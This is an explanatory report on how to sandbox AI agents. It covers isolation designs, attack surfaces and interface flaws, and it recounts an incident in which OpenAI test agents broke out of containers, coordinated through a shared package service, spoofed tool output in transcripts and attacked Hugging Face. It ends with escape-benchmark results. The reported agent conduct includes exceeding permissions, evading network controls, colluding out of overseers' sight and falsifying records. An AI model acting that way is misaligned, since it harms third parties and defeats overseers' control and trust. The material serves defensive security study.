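| E2B | MicroVM (Firecracker) | 13 | 55 | 0 |
| microsandbox | MicroVM (libkrun) | 25 | No filter | 0 |
| gVisor | User-space kernel | 41 | 84 | 2 |
| Daytona | Container (runc) | 62 | No filter | 10 |

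The order is what the designs would predict, although Daytona is a poor example of a container because it turns off Docker's usual filter.

The researchers also listed 14 kernel functions and devices that past attacks had relied on and checked how many the code inside each sandbox could reach. It could reach 5 in gVisor, 7 in E2B, 11 in both microsandbox and Daytona, and 12 in Arrakis. The counts for microVMs such as microsandbox and Arrakis aren't directly comparable with the count for Daytona, which is a container, because code in a microVM reaches these functions in the virtual machine's own kernel, whereas code in Daytona reaches them in the host's. The same flaw would therefore give an attacker the whole server in Daytona but only one virtual machine in a microVM.

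### A small surface can still have flaws

Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted about 3,500 flaws published in the Linux kernel in the two years to May 2026, and 11 in the software behind all five products. They didn't estimate how many of the kernel flaws a sandboxed program could use, so the ratio exaggerates the difference in danger. Still, a container is exposed to any kernel flaw that an ordinary program can trigger, while gVisor keeps most of them out of reach. A program in a microVM encounters these flaws mainly in the microVM's own kernel, which the operator can choose and update separately.

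All four flaws in runc, the program that starts most containers, could let code escape to some degree. So could three of the four flaws in Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor, all published in 2026. Two of those three were in the simulated hardware, and the third was in a helper program that adds restrictions around Firecracker. The developers released fixes the day they announced the flaws, and nobody had published a complete attack that used one to take control of a host.

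Firecracker has the tightest filter of the five, yet both of its flaws were in the part the filter leaves open. A small attack surface limits what an attacker can reach, but its size is a poor guide to how many flaws it contains.

None of gVisor's three flaws could let code escape the sandbox, so its recent record is better than that of the microVMs, which are usually ranked as stronger. The counts are too small to reverse that ranking, and Google often fixes a gVisor flaw months before it is publicly listed, so some may never be listed. But Google also tests gVisor continuously with automatically generated input and publishes the results, which none of the microVM projects does. The count of zero for libkrun, the software behind microsandbox, is even weaker evidence, because libkrun has no public testing programme of this kind. The researchers treat its safety as unmeasured.

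Even a strongly designed boundary needs updates to stay secure. When the researchers checked in May 2026, E2B's default self-hosted installation used a version of Firecracker that was 399 days old, and Arrakis had not updated Cloud Hypervisor for more than 471 days. Both lacked fixes for serious flaws. Daytona, which had the weakest boundary, was up to date.

### Convenience features enlarge the surface

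A bare microVM has very little to attack, but it is awkward to use. Most features that make a sandbox easier to use work by having a program on the host process more of the sandbox's data.

**Shared folders** need a program on the host to open, read and write files for the sandbox. gVisor uses a separate process for this. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) studies how shared storage can leak information between containers and between virtual machines. It notes that gVisor doesn't necessarily make private copies of the host's files. Copying the ten contracts into the office agent's sandbox at the start would avoid a live connection to the user's disk.

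**Displays** let a user watch an agent operate a browser or desktop program, but they expose the host software that interprets the sandbox's images or drawing commands. Giving the sandbox direct access to a graphics card also exposes the card itself. Firecracker doesn't support direct access, while Cloud Hypervisor does because some AI work needs it.

Networking gives an agent more to attack, namely a simulated network card and the software that forwards its traffic. A proxy that checks addresses or inserts credentials makes the sandbox safer in other ways, but it is also exposed because it has to read whatever the agent sends. Cloud Hypervisor's developers keep separate test programs for 18 of its components, including the network card, disk, console and clock, which gives some idea of how many parts of a fuller virtual machine have to work correctly.

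Running one sandbox inside another can also enlarge the attack surface. Arrakis had the most reachable functions partly because its standard image lets code inside it create virtual machines. For containers, shayon.dev describes developers who want a separate inner sandbox for each job and find that setting one up requires a special permission. The easy way to get it is to run the outer container in "privileged" mode, but this weakens the outer boundary by granting every other special permission and removing the system-call filter. Granting only the permission that the inner sandbox needs avoids most of the damage.

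### Many weak boundaries or one strong one

Designers who want a fresh sandbox for every call usually choose process sandboxes, because these start much faster than microVMs. Suppose the office agent reads ten contracts, adds them up with one program, looks up ten suppliers and sends one e-mail. Those 22 calls run in 22 process sandboxes, each with narrow permissions, but all on one kernel. If code in one sandbox uses a flaw to take control of the kernel, it controls the software that enforces the other 21. Destroying the sandbox after the call doesn't help, because the kernel keeps running.

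If the whole agent runs in one microVM instead, the same kernel flaw would give an attacker control of the virtual machine but not the user's computer. But a malicious search plug-in in that virtual machine could read the contracts without exploiting a flaw, because nothing separates it from them.

The two designs therefore fail against different attackers. Weak sandboxes around each tool stop a plug-in that takes whatever it can reach, which requires no special skill. A microVM around the whole agent stops code that can compromise a kernel, as long as what needs protecting is outside the microVM. For the office agent, the contracts and the mailbox connection are inside, so the microVM protects the rest of the user's computer better than it protects the data the agent was given to work on.

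A designer can have both by giving each plug-in its own microVM, though this takes the extra memory and start-up time described earlier. The microVMs still run on one hypervisor and usually use the same program to simulate their hardware, so a single flaw in either could expose all of them. This shared code is far smaller than a full kernel. Apple takes this approach on its computers, where its Containerization framework runs each container in a lightweight virtual machine with its own kernel.

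WebAssembly, which IronClaw uses for some of its tools, is another option for sandboxing small tools. Its code starts very quickly and makes no system calls, so an attacker would need a flaw in the software that runs it, or in one of the functions that the surrounding program provides, to escape. This would suit a search tool that sends a query and returns a list. It is less suitable for a shell that has to run whatever program the model writes, because many programs and libraries don't yet work in WebAssembly.

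### Every division creates an interface

Parts of a single program usually trust each other, so one part accepts data from another without checking it. If a designer puts a boundary between them, the same call may come from a component that an attacker controls. A receiving part that still trusts the data can become a confused deputy, which means the attacker gets it to misuse its own privileges without breaching the boundary. This can happen in several places, including the harness.

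Lefeuvre, Bădoiu and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Impact of Interface Vulnerabilities in Compartmentalized Software*, measured how common such flaws are. They examined 39 ways of dividing 25 popular programs, including web servers and image tools. Earlier research had proposed 16 of these divisions. Their testing tool sat at the planned boundary while the program ran. It treated one side as hostile, altered the data that side sent across, and recorded whether the other side crashed.

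The tool found 629 distinct flaws, and only three of the 39 divisions had none. More than three-quarters had at least one flaw that let the hostile side change memory beyond the boundary. Some of the divisions were meant to protect a sensitive part of the program, such as the code that handles encryption keys, from the rest. All of these had a flaw that would let an attacker read memory of their choice from the protected side.

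The number of flaws in an interface depended on the kind of data that crossed it, not on the interface's size. Interfaces for add-on modules were among the worst, because they expose much of the main program's internal state to the module so that it can do almost anything quickly. One web server's module interface had only one function but 71 flaws. That function passed a structure with more than 75 fields, many of which pointed to further structures. Moving the boundary inward, to a library that the module used, reduced the number of flaws found by a factor of 5.5, although the library had more functions.

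In all three clean divisions, data went only one way, from the trusted program to a component that wrote it to a file or a log, and nothing came back that could do harm.

In about a third of the cases where the hostile side was an untrusted component, bad data also crashed parts of the program that the component had no direct contact with, because a trusted part had received the data and passed it on unchecked. Lefeuvre and colleagues therefore recommend that the receiving side copy and check data as soon as it arrives. They also advise against sharing internal state, and conclude that many interfaces need a new design, not just a few extra checks.

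These programs were not designed to be divided, so the study shows what happens when developers add boundaries to existing software and change nothing else. Developers do better when they plan for parts that distrust each other. *SoK* (Lefeuvre, Dautenhahn and colleagues, 2024), a later survey, covers 211 research works and 61 programs in everyday use that run in separate parts. It finds that the separation works in practice. In OpenSSH, for example, which people use to log in to other machines, separation has stopped attackers from using some flaws to run code with more authority. But researchers have also reported flaws in the interfaces between parts of OpenSSH, Firefox, Nginx and Chrome, all of which have experienced security teams.

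Dividing a program more finely brings each part closer to having only the permissions it needs, but the new boundaries run through the program's inner workings, where interfaces are harder to guard. Nearly all of the survey's 61 programs have no more than two or three kinds of part, and developers chose the boundaries by hand in all but one program. This suggests that giving each of an agent's forty plug-ins a separate policy and interface could be hard to do well.

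Agents have an advantage over these programs because their tools normally exchange text or structured messages, not addresses in shared memory. That rules out many of the 629 flaws, but the patterns still apply. An e-mail tool that accepts a message and reports only "sent" or "failed" is close to the one-way interfaces that had no flaws. A search tool that returns whole web pages is at the other extreme. If the harness passes a page to the shell for processing, the shell receives hostile data from a tool it has no connection to. Checking the format of each message also doesn't remove instructions from the model's shared context.

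Lists of forbidden input are an especially weak check. Rashidi describes ShellSieve, a study of 1,709 lists that developers published to stop agents from running dangerous commands. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists failed, depending on the kind of evasion the researchers tried. Developers have much less to anticipate when a check accepts only a few known forms, such as a whole number or an approved address.

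### The count for the office agent

The table shows the number of boundaries and interfaces for the office agent's 22 calls. An interface here is any point where data crosses the edge of a sandbox to reach another program or a resource, not counting the kernel or hypervisor underneath. The four tools form six pairs, and the third column shows how many of those pairs have a boundary between them.

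| Design | Sandboxes | Pairs of tools kept apart | Interfaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole agent in one sandbox | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| One sandbox for each plug-in | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Fresh sandbox for each call | 22 | 6 | 7 kinds, used 43 times |
| Harness outside, shell inside | 1 | 3 | 1 |

A sandbox around the whole agent needs openings to the user, the model, the contracts folder, the search service and the mailbox. With a sandbox for each plug-in, there are seven kinds of interface: four between the harness and the tools, and three between tools and outside resources. The shell needs no outside resource because its scratch directory can be inside its sandbox. A fresh sandbox for each call uses the same seven kinds, so developers have no more code to secure, but a hostile tool or document has more chances to pass something through those interfaces.

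The last row, with its single interface, looks best only because the table leaves out tools that have no boundary. The file reader, search tool and e-mail tool all run beside the harness, so a flaw in any of them exposes it directly.

Seven interfaces aren't necessarily more dangerous than five, because size was a poor guide to danger in the study of existing programs. Four narrow connections that each carry one type of request may be easier to secure than one opening that carries everything. The total stays manageable only if the tools communicate through the harness, which takes *n* connections for *n* tools. Letting every tool talk directly to every other adds *n*(*n* − 1)/2 more, which is six for the office agent and 45 for an agent with ten tools. IsolateGPT's hub avoids this growth, but every message then depends on the hub's checks.

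### Programs outside that trust the agent's work

In four coding tools, Pillar Security found that trusted programs acted on files that came from inside the sandbox. This problem caused almost every boundary failure that Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) describe in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*.

A sandbox around the whole agent, even a strong microVM, can't protect the user's own software when it opens the agent's files outside the sandbox, which is where those files are meant to be used. Finer sandboxes reduce the number of tools that can write to a given place. The search plug-in, for example, doesn't need permission to change project files. But a coding agent's file editor does, and a program that trusts those files will accept the editor's changes whether the editor shares a sandbox or has its own.

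Any remedy has to cover the programs that read the files the agent writes. Cohen and colleagues recommend running such programs under the same restrictions as the agent where possible, and asking for approval when an agent changes a file that can make other software run. They also suggest recording which files the agent wrote, so that software outside the sandbox can treat them differently from the user's own.

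## How far a compromise spreads

A compromise can spread beyond the component where it began, for example when trusted software opens an agent's files. Security engineers call it lateral movement when an attacker uses control of one component to get into others. Preventing this is the main reason to use finer sandboxes, and a simple count shows how much difference they make to the office agent.

### Counting what an attacker can reach

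The office agent has four resources: the contracts folder, the scratch directory, the search service and the mailbox. The table shows how many of them an attacker can use in each design, if the attacker can't escape any sandbox and the tools share only the harness and the model.

| Design | Malicious search plug-in | Malicious program in the shell | Model working against the user |
|---|---|---|---|
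| Whole agent in one sandbox | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| One sandbox for each plug-in | 1, plus the text it returns | 1, plus the text it returns | 4 |
| Fresh sandbox for each call | 1 during each call, plus the text it returns | 1 during each call, plus the text it returns | 4 |
| Harness outside, shell inside | Up to 4 | 1, plus the text it returns | 4 |

A malicious search plug-in in its own sandbox can only contact the search service, which any search plug-in must do, and return text to the model. If it runs beside the harness, as in the last row, it may have whatever access the harness has.

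Even with separate sandboxes, an attacker may reach more than 1 resource, because the text a plug-in returns can tell the model to misuse the other three tools. If the model obeys with probability *q*, the attacker can expect to reach 1 + 3*q* resources, or 1.15 for an illustrative *q* of 5%. But the office agent looks up ten suppliers, which gives the plug-in ten chances. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and the expected number of resources rises to 2.2. Any small risk grows in this way when an agent reads a lot of untrusted text.

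A model that works against the user can reach all four resources in every design without exploiting a flaw. It can call the file reader to read a contract and then call the e-mail tool to send it, and the harness is supposed to carry out both calls. Separate sandboxes can still limit how the model uses each resource, because it has to go through each tool's functions and can't write a program that uses the mailbox connection directly.

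The count also leaves out how resources combine. To steal a contract, an attacker has to read it and send it somewhere. With a sandbox for each plug-in, the file reader can open contracts but has no network connection. The search plug-in has a connection but can get a contract only if the model passes it on. The e-mail plug-in can both read private messages and send them, so it could leak them on its own.

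### Shared services and shared credentials

Tools and agents in separate sandboxes often share more than the table accounts for. They may install software from the same package store, save results in the same database, or log in to a service with the same credential.

A shared service can let sandboxes communicate with one another if code in one can write something to the service that code in another can read. If the service has internet access and the sandboxes don't, it may also become a confused deputy that makes outside connections on their behalf.

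A service that all sandboxes can read and write connects every pair of them, so *m* sandboxes have *m*(*m* − 1)/2 such connections. The office agent's 22 single-call sandboxes would have 231, however narrow their other permissions were. If the sandboxes also share one credential, it doesn't identify which of them sent a request. The service therefore can't give them different permissions, and its operator can't revoke one sandbox's access without cutting off the rest.

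In mid-2026, OpenAI ran agents in separate containers that shared a package service and a credential for it. The agents exchanged messages through the service and used it to reach the internet. Some then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

### The test and its sandboxes

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes the 898-task benchmark OpenAI used. In each task, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and has to turn the flaw into a working attack. It proves success by retrieving a flag, a secret piece of text that it can't obtain by permitted means. The agent and its target are in separate containers.

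The benchmark's own results had already shown that agents often exploit a flaw other than the one specified in the task. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, 90 of them this way.

To measure its models' full ability, OpenAI turned off the safeguards that normally stop them from carrying out attacks. An unreleased research model, trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, was responsible for most of what followed. The publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

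According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, each run had its own container, with tools such as a shell and Python, so each sandbox held one agent's work and isolated it from other agents' containers. OpenAI controlled network access separately. The containers in these tests had no direct internet connection, but they could install packages from Artifactory, a JFrog program that OpenAI hosted internally. Artifactory stores software packages and downloads missing ones from the internet. Many containers used the same Artifactory credential.

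METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) confirms that OpenAI meant to isolate the agents fully from one another. But Artifactory wasn't designed to keep its users' activity separate, so an agent that looked at the stored packages could see what others had been installing, even before any of them tried to communicate.

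### From one note to a message board

The agents' first messages date from training runs two months before the break-in. On 8 May, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using online documents that it couldn't open. It tried and failed to make the package service fetch them, but the attempt accidentally left a file in the service. On 12 May, another agent needed a missing file and left a note there asking for it. Other agents found such notes the next day and began to write their own.

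The shared credential allowed agents to write to the service as well as read from it, so they could leave the notes using permissions OpenAI had given them, without exploiting a software flaw.

By 26 May, agents had also found a flaw that let them reach the internet through the service. An internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access around that time. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run used another flaw to go from the shared credential to administrator access. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced it to agents using the service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

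On 4 July, the agents' traffic overloaded the service and it went down. OpenAI took it offline and rebuilt it, which erased the messages. It also removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the functions behind the known route to administrator access, and limited the kinds of requests agents could make. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

By the end of 8 July, agents had regained internet access through the rebuilt service and started a new message board in it. According to METR, the minimal permissions needed to install packages were enough to leave a message.

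This is the closest the incident came to an experiment on shared credentials. Removing the credential helped close one route to administrator access, but the agents could still communicate because each could see what others had left on the service. Giving each run its own credential would have made the messages easier to trace, but probably would not have stopped them.

### Which boundaries held

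OpenAI's report describes how one agent reached the internet on the night of 9 July. The table lists the boundaries in the order the agent encountered them.

| Boundary | What happened |
|---|---|
| Container for the run | Gave way, and the agent got into the virtual machine (VM) that the container ran in |
| Parent VM | The agent gained full administrator rights inside it; the report describes no escape to the physical machine |
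| Outbound network controls | Refused the agent's attempt to connect to the internet |
| Shared package service | Gave way, and the agent reached the internet through it |

Another agent had independently gained the same control of the parent VM earlier that day.

The network controls correctly blocked a direct connection to the internet, but they had to let the containers use the package service, which did have internet access. Once the agent could make the service send requests for it, it could bypass the block.

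OpenAI's timeline also shows that agents didn't have to break through these boundaries in order. They reached an outside website in the first minutes of 8 July, the day before the first parent VM takeover the report describes. A stronger sandbox for each run could have kept agents out of the VM, but it would have left the route through the package service open.

METR found that some agents escaped their containers and interfered with the system that carried out their tool calls, so that the transcript showed false output. About 7% of the transcripts it examined contained such output, all of it apparently from small tests. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately received, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding.

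METR found no case in which an agent managed to erase an earlier entry. This suggests a limit to the benefit of keeping the session record outside the sandbox. An outside record can protect entries that the harness has already saved, but if an agent controls the system that returns its results, the harness may save false results exactly as it received them.

### Agents that pooled their work

Three hours after the first message on the new board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The shared service connected about 719,000 pairs of agents, none of which could have communicated this way if a private service had confined each agent to its own run.

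Most of the discussion came from agents that were stuck. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the benchmark had 898 tasks, 198 of which none of the company's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in *ExploitGym* that not every task has a proven attack, so some of the 198 may have no solution. According to METR, the benchmark's designers estimate that 30–40% of tasks are impossible.

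Pooling let agents run some experiments that none could have run alone. Agents sometimes risked their chance of success to learn something useful to the others. One agent set up a way to send back information about the scoring after its run had ended. Others disabled their own target programs to test whether altered, easier ones would replace them.

The agent that started the main board also sent its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The newer agent then assigned work to hundreds of others. The notes were in the shared service, where they could outlast the run that produced them. Agents from a different model later found material there from an earlier attack and used it to regain administrator access.

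OpenAI and METR differ about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI describes agents trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked. They had already worked out how to calculate the flags, but believed that the program would reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how flags were obtained, so the attack couldn't have improved the agents' scores.

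### Modal and Hugging Face

On the way to Hugging Face, the agents took over a container at Modal, a company that rents out computing power. A customer was using the container for a related benchmark, and the application running in it accepted requests without a login. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Modal's top technology executive had confirmed access to a customer's asset. OpenAI's report quotes Modal as saying that its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way".

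Both statements can be true, because an agent gained full control inside one customer's container, but the boundary between that container and the rest of Modal's platform held. The container was still useful to the agents because it had internet access and could run their programs. They used it to relay requests to Hugging Face and other services.

The agents relied heavily on credentials to move through Hugging Face. On 10 July, one agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. The next day, agents used such credentials, together with flaws in Hugging Face's software, to run code on a server that processes datasets. They found more credentials there, which gave them access to other systems. Within 13 hours, they had expanded their access from that one server to administrator-level control of several clusters (groups of machines managed together). In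 all, they ran code on 41 of these servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Credentials with narrow permissions stopped one agent. It obtained temporary credentials for a single Hugging Face machine and used them to read information about that machine, but Hugging Face's systems denied its requests for wider listings and stored secrets. Other agents got further with more powerful credentials, so the separation between machines depended partly on what each machine's credentials allowed.

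Hugging Face cut off the agents on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July, before anyone knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. On 19 July, agents at OpenAI used cloud credentials to read 956 stored secrets. Agents also gained administrator control of a cluster, and some escaped from a container that ran the package service by using a publicly known flaw in the host's kernel. An alert that day led OpenAI to start shutting down the tests, and on 20 July it connected the activity to Hugging Face. It has since removed the package service from this environment and now requires VM-based sandboxes for high-risk code.

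### Did the test need the package service?

Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of the security company LangGuard AI, told the news site The Stack that agents didn't need a live package service. Keirstead would have had them request packages from people, or from agents outside the sandbox, who would put the packages in a read-only location. Sandboxed agents could then install software but not leave messages there or use a package service to reach the internet.

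OpenAI provided the service because some work needed new packages. Sending requests through an internal service was more reliable and avoided giving every container direct access to public package sites. This was a sensible restriction compared with an open internet connection.

The benchmark's designers had allowed package installation too. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, quotes their rules, which permitted connections to two standard package sources and to the tools needed to build one of the target programs, and blocked everything else. It is hard to supply every package in advance, because agents may need new ones as they work. In the recorded sessions described earlier, almost a third of agents imported new packages after their first turn.

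Keirstead's criticism of the live connection is stronger. Agents can install packages from a read-only store with no internet access. A person couldn't review every request across tens of thousands of runs, but OpenAI could have stocked such a store with common packages and accepted that some runs would fail. That tradeoff would have been reasonable for a test in which agents are supposed to attack software.

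Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adopts a similar rule for its cybersecurity tests. By default, they should have no outside connection except to the model, and the keys for that connection should stay outside the sandbox. Anthropic also says its earlier security work included retiring shared internal services. Its own incidents are weak evidence on how finely to sandbox agents, since Anthropic found that each run involved a single Claude instance and that a configuration mistake had left the internet open.

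The Stack reported in July that, on the evidence then available, the package service was to blame, not the design of OpenAI's sandboxes. The technical report published in August complicates that conclusion because it shows that agents also escaped their containers. But the service was the more important weakness because it had given agents internet access before they escaped.

### Whether finer sandboxes would have helped

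OpenAI didn't repeat the test with a separate sandbox for each tool or call, so the incident can't show how many agents that design would have stopped. But the details are enough to work out which routes it would have closed.

If each call had run in a fresh sandbox, and only calls that installed packages could contact the service, a program that the model ran for another purpose couldn't have reached the service. But the model chose the calls, so it could still have left a message at any time by making an installation call. The last column of the office agent's table covers this case, where splitting up the tools doesn't reduce what a model can reach through permitted calls.

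A narrower tool would have given more protection. The harness could have fetched packages itself, accepting from the model only the name and version of an approved package. The model could then have asked for a package but not written its own request to the service. This would also have required hiding each run's requests from other runs, because agents can use even a list of recent downloads to pass messages if they choose what appears on it.

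Dividing the service would probably have helped more than dividing each agent. Giving each run its own copy of the service would have prevented agents from communicating through it, though a copy with internet access could still have given its agent a way out. A read-only store without internet access would have prevented both. Neither change requires a separate sandbox for each tool.

The evidence for this comes mostly from OpenAI, although the security company CrowdStrike helped validate the main findings. METR saw about 1,300 transcripts during six days at OpenAI's offices, but it relied heavily on AI agents to read them, and its agreement excluded assessing the safeguards. METR is therefore a better source on how the agents communicated than on why particular boundaries failed.

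The conditions were also unusual. OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks that required hacking, let some of them run for days, and left out its normal safeguards. In a later test, it found that giving agents ChatGPT's usual harness and instructions could reduce their tendency to attack its infrastructure more than a hundredfold. So the incident is a poor guide to how often an office agent would try the same thing, but the routes through shared services would still exist for one that did.

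## Which boundaries have held against models told to escape

OpenAI's agents escaped from their containers while trying to pass a hacking test. Other researchers have told models to escape, which is a clearer test of a boundary because a sandbox can't pass just because the model never tried to leave. In public tests so far, the strongest models have escaped from containers with known weaknesses and from an ordinary virtual machine, while a microVM held in one test. Nearly all of this evidence is about how strong a boundary is, rather than whether to put it around the whole agent, each plug-in or each call.

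### A container inside a virtual machine

The main public test is SandboxEscapeBench, which researchers at AISI and the University of Oxford built and presented at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, describe 18 tasks, each with a known weakness that the researchers put there on purpose. Four of the weaknesses are in software that manages groups of containers. Eight are in a container's settings or the programs that run it, and six involve the kernel. A trial goes as follows:

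1. Inspect, AISI's testing software, starts a virtual machine with a flag in one of its files, and then starts a container inside that machine.
2. It tells the model that it is in a container and has to get the flag from the machine outside. It doesn't say what the weakness is.
3. The model sends shell commands, which run in the container, and reads the results. In most tasks it has administrator rights inside the container.
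4. The trial counts as an escape only if the model submits the exact text of the flag before it runs out of tokens.

The virtual machine protects the researchers' own computers by confining any model that escapes from the container. The test measures only whether a model can escape from the container.

One security expert rated each task from 1 to 5 by how long a professional would need. Level 1 meant under ten minutes and level 5 meant an hour or two. Two other experts rated the tasks independently, and the three ratings for any task were within two levels of each other.

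While building the benchmark described in AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, the researchers found that models had escaped in four unplanned ways. Two relied on default login settings in the virtual machine, which the researchers replaced. The other two used kernel flaws other than the intended one, and the researchers removed the features or permissions these escapes needed. The paper presents the four escapes as a sign of how easily gaps get into container set-ups, even when the designers are thinking about security.

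### From half the trials to every task

In the first round, nine models made five attempts at each task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Companies released stronger models within two months of publication, and the researchers tested these with a limit of 100 million tokens. The table shows the escape rate for eight of the models, as a percentage of trials.

| Model | Token limit | Level 1 (3 tasks) | Level 2 (3) | Level 3 (7) | Level 4 (2) | Level 5 (3) | All trials |
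|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 million | 67% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.5 million | 100% | 100% | 17% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 100% | 100% | 41% | 0% | 0% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 100% | 100% | 41% | 0% | 14% | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 100% | 87% | 66% | 0% | 47% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 100% | 100% | 69% | 0% | 33% | 66% |
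| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | 100% | 100% | 71% | 0% | 47% | 68% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 100% | 100% | 86% | 30% | 87% | 84% |

Marchand and colleagues give three overall figures for Opus 4.5. It escaped in 44 trials, which is 49% of the 90 planned. The table gives 52% because the full results cover only 84 trials. The third figure, 56%, matches the share of tasks that Opus 4.5 solved at least once (10 of 18).

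The paper also states that no model in the first round succeeded at level 4 or 5, but its full results show Opus 4.5 succeeding in two of five attempts at one level 5 task. Opus 4.5 had found one of the four unplanned routes in this task, which may explain the discrepancy. The two best models in the first round, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, escaped every time at levels 1 and 2, about 40% of the time at level 3, and hardly ever above that. Weaker models often failed even at level 1, where GPT-5-nano, the least successful, escaped in 20% of trials.

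Some low scores reflect a model that stopped early. GPT-5.2 escaped in 27% of trials, well below the older GPT-5, but it stopped before reaching the token limit in 92% of its failures and often asked for proof of authorisation. The Claude models in the first round nearly always continued until they ran out of tokens. A low score from a model that stops early is poor evidence that the container would hold if the model kept trying.

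Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved every task at least once but failed in 14 of its 90 trials. In all 14, the sandbox had stopped responding, typically because the model's attack had crashed it. Half of these failures were on the two level 4 tasks, which is why the model scored lower at level 4 than at level 5.

Part of the improvement may come from the larger token limit. In the first round, a model's success rate *r* rose roughly with the logarithm of its token limit *C*:

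*r* ≈ *a* + *b* log₁₀ *C*,

so each tenfold increase in tokens added about the same number of percentage points. The later models had 40 times as many tokens. On the harder tasks, their success levelled off before the limit, but Marchand and colleagues attribute this largely to the crashes and don't treat it as evidence that the models had reached the limit of their ability.

Solving every task at least once is also easier than solving each one reliably. A model that escapes in one trial out of five has about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of escaping at least once in five independent trials. If nobody is watching, this is the figure that matters, because an agent has to escape only once and many of the first-round attempts cost about a dollar each. If somebody notices the first crash and stops the agent, the success rate per trial is a better guide, which is why the researchers count crashes as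 failures. But an alert helps only if someone acts on it, and OpenAI's staff let a run continue after their monitoring tool had raised one.

### How often containers have such flaws

The benchmark had no monitoring, and the models didn't have to hide their actions. It also didn't test escapes from virtual machines. The weaknesses it tests are all publicly documented, and the kernel flaws date from 2016 to 2022, so an operator who installs updates should have fixed them long ago. According to AISI, every escape in the first round used an already disclosed weakness. But the models had a simple harness and no search tool, so a better-equipped agent might do better.

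The largest gap is that every container in the test had a flaw. If *f* is the probability that a sandbox has a flaw of this kind, and *s* is the probability that a model escapes when it does, the probability of an escape is

*P* = *f* × *s*.

SandboxEscapeBench gives every test container a flaw that allows escape, and estimates Mythos Preview's chance of escaping at 84%. The overall chance of escape would be 0.8% if one real container in a hundred had such a flaw, and 17% if one in five did. Nobody has published a good estimate of how common these flaws are in the containers where people run agents, so the scores don't show how likely an escape is in practice.

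There are only indirect clues to *f*. Marchand and colleagues believe that the easier flaws often occur in developers' tools and hastily built agents, but they didn't count them. After its own incidents, Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts of past test runs that showed signs of internet access. It found the four incidents it already knew about, all in tests from one partner, and no others as serious. This count covers only mistakes that led to serious harm, so it would miss a test environment with the same mistake if the model never used it.

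Even with *f* unknown, the benchmark shows that an operator can't assume the agent inside a container will miss a small configuration mistake. All but the smallest model in the table escaped from the level 1 containers in every trial. Marchand and colleagues recommend treating ordinary Docker isolation as insufficient by default.

### Sandboxes without planted flaws

A harder test is to give the model a sandbox that its operators believe is secure. Before releasing Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave an early version to outside testers. According to the system card, the report a developer publishes about a new model, Mythos Preview was very good at escaping through known flaws and configuration mistakes but found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date software. So a model that could solve all 18 planted tasks still failed to escape a sandbox with no known flaws, though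 the testers limited its tokens and Anthropic expected it to do better with a higher limit.

In another test, a simulated user told an earlier version of the model to escape from a secured computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. Network restrictions were supposed to limit the computer to a few chosen online services, but the model got past them, gained broad internet access and sent the message. Without being asked, it also posted details of its method on several public websites. According to Anthropic, the computer was separate from the system running the model itself, and the model showed no ability to reach the company's internal systems.

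By August, there was evidence that virtual machines (VMs) could fail too. *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), from the security company Trail of Bits, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber escaped from an ordinary VM on a tester's Linux computer, even after the tester had updated the software. The tester then tried Firecracker, a microVM. The model crashed the whole computer but didn't escape, although the tester thinks it might have with more time.

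This is one person's experience on one computer, with an older version of Linux and some of the processor's protections turned off, so it can't be used to estimate how often escapes succeed. But a single escape disproves the assumption that any virtual machine will do. The evidence in favour of Firecracker is weaker, since a later attempt could succeed where this one failed, though the result is consistent with how little of the host a microVM exposes.

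The crash also matters to anyone who runs many sandboxes on one machine, because an escape attempt that reaches no data can still interrupt everything running there. If each of the office agent's 22 calls had its own microVM on one host, a crash like this would stop all 22, along with any other agents on that host.

Results for later models are scattered. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports five tests of cyber capability and AISI's tests on simulated networks, but not SandboxEscapeBench. The omission is understandable, since Mythos Preview had already solved every task and the public version was no longer much use for comparing the strongest models. AISI also has a private set of tasks.

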